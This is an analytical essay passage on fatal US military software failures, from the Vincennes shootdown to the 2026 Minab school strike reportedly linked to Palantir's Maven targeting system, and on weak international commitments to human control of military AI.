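American military software caused fatal accidents long before these systems existed. In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces several such accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system. The soldiers or sailors who will use it have little say until the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

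In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Years earlier Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to calculate this from altitude readings during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy gave feedback on the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The Navy's 153-page report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but does not mention RCA.

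During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. When a third battery locked on to an American fighter, the pilot destroyed it. The Patriot had already had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemies in training. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which station was steering. The touch-screen controls were so awkward that operators regularly switched them off, and nobody had consulted the Navy's experts on designing equipment for people.

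Ding contrasts these with software that an Air Force team called Kessel Run built with constant feedback from users. The software scheduled flights during the 2021 Kabul evacuation, and when it struggled with the number of flights, engineers fixed it within 12 hours.

The evidence for Ding's explanation is suggestive but limited. The three accidents also involved tired or inexperienced crews and split-second decisions, and a mistake in Kabul would probably have been less deadly. Ding picked systems that had failed, so the cases can't show how often waterfall software works well. He studied only the United States, partly because he had access to its records and engineers, so the cases can't show whether autocracies do better. They do show that a free press and an elected Congress don't guarantee that a dangerous display gets fixed. Officials left some known faults in place, but no one seems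 to have weighed the deaths those faults might cause against the cost of repairs.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

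The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International, reports that a wall went up between the school and the base some time from 2013 to 2016. The school also had its own website, but an American targeting database still listed the site as military. According to a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes years earlier, but nobody updated the main database. Officials also blamed rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

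The AI was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets and weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude was built into it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. But sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the error, and the retired general David Petraeus thinks a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

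Wrong records can kill people even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and no database showed that the embassy had moved. Maven's main contribution at Minab may have been speed. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. If one target record in 1,000 contained an error this serious, the military would make such a mistake about every ten days at 100 targets a day, and about every day at 1,000. That assumes officers checked each target as carefully as before, though they would probably have less time to do so.

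The table puts the same questions to Minab as to the earlier accidents.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | McCain, 2017 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew beforehand | An engineer had asked for a better display | The system confused friends and enemies in training | Crews kept switching off the touch screens | Some analysts knew the site had changed |
| Who bore the risk | Airline passengers | American and British aircrew | The ship's crew | Iranian children and teachers |
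| Pressure | A battle with Iranian boats | About a minute to decide | Long shifts and too few staff | More than 1,000 targets in a day |
| Official disclosure | A report in seven weeks | Reports within about two years | Reports in ten weeks | None by late November |
| What changed | Compensation almost eight years later | New software and displays | Plans for physical throttles | Tighter checks on targets |

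The United States has handled disclosure much worse after the Minab strike than after its earlier accidents. President Trump at first tried to blame Iran, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Within two weeks, the press had reported that a preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible, and more than 160 Democrats in Congress had written to the Pentagon asking about the strike. In April, the investigators sent their findings to US Central Command, which ran the war. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported further demands for publication. By October, the Pentagon was planning to hold the report back until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon had still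 not published the findings on 26 November.

Almost everything known about the inquiry comes from officials who talked to reporters, which few Chinese officials would dare to do. The leaks also suggest that the facts were not fully concealed within the military. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), so it seems to have learned something without admitting fault. No official is known to have been punished. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

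The strike did not slow the campaign either. NASA grounded the Shuttle after Challenger, but the American military had hit 13,000 targets in Iran within a month and made Maven a permanent programme in March. As *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, order an independent audit or account to the public after killing many civilians. The war became unpopular, and Trump acknowledged that it had probably contributed to his party's defeats in the November elections. But the people of Minab could not vote in those elections, and American voters may have objected more to the war's cost and length than to the strike.

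### Human control on paper

Governments find it easiest to promise human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a person involved in any decision to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control that decision, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. But they signed no agreement and set up no way to check compliance. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

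Promises about other weapons are weaker. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed guidelines for military AI at a summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed. The United States supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, but in late 2025 it voted against one, as Russia did. American policy on military AI can change with an election, which makes it harder for China to rely on an American promise.

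After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in either side's written statements. Even a written promise that humans will be "involved" could mean very little, since, if Petraeus is right, a person approved the strike on Minab.
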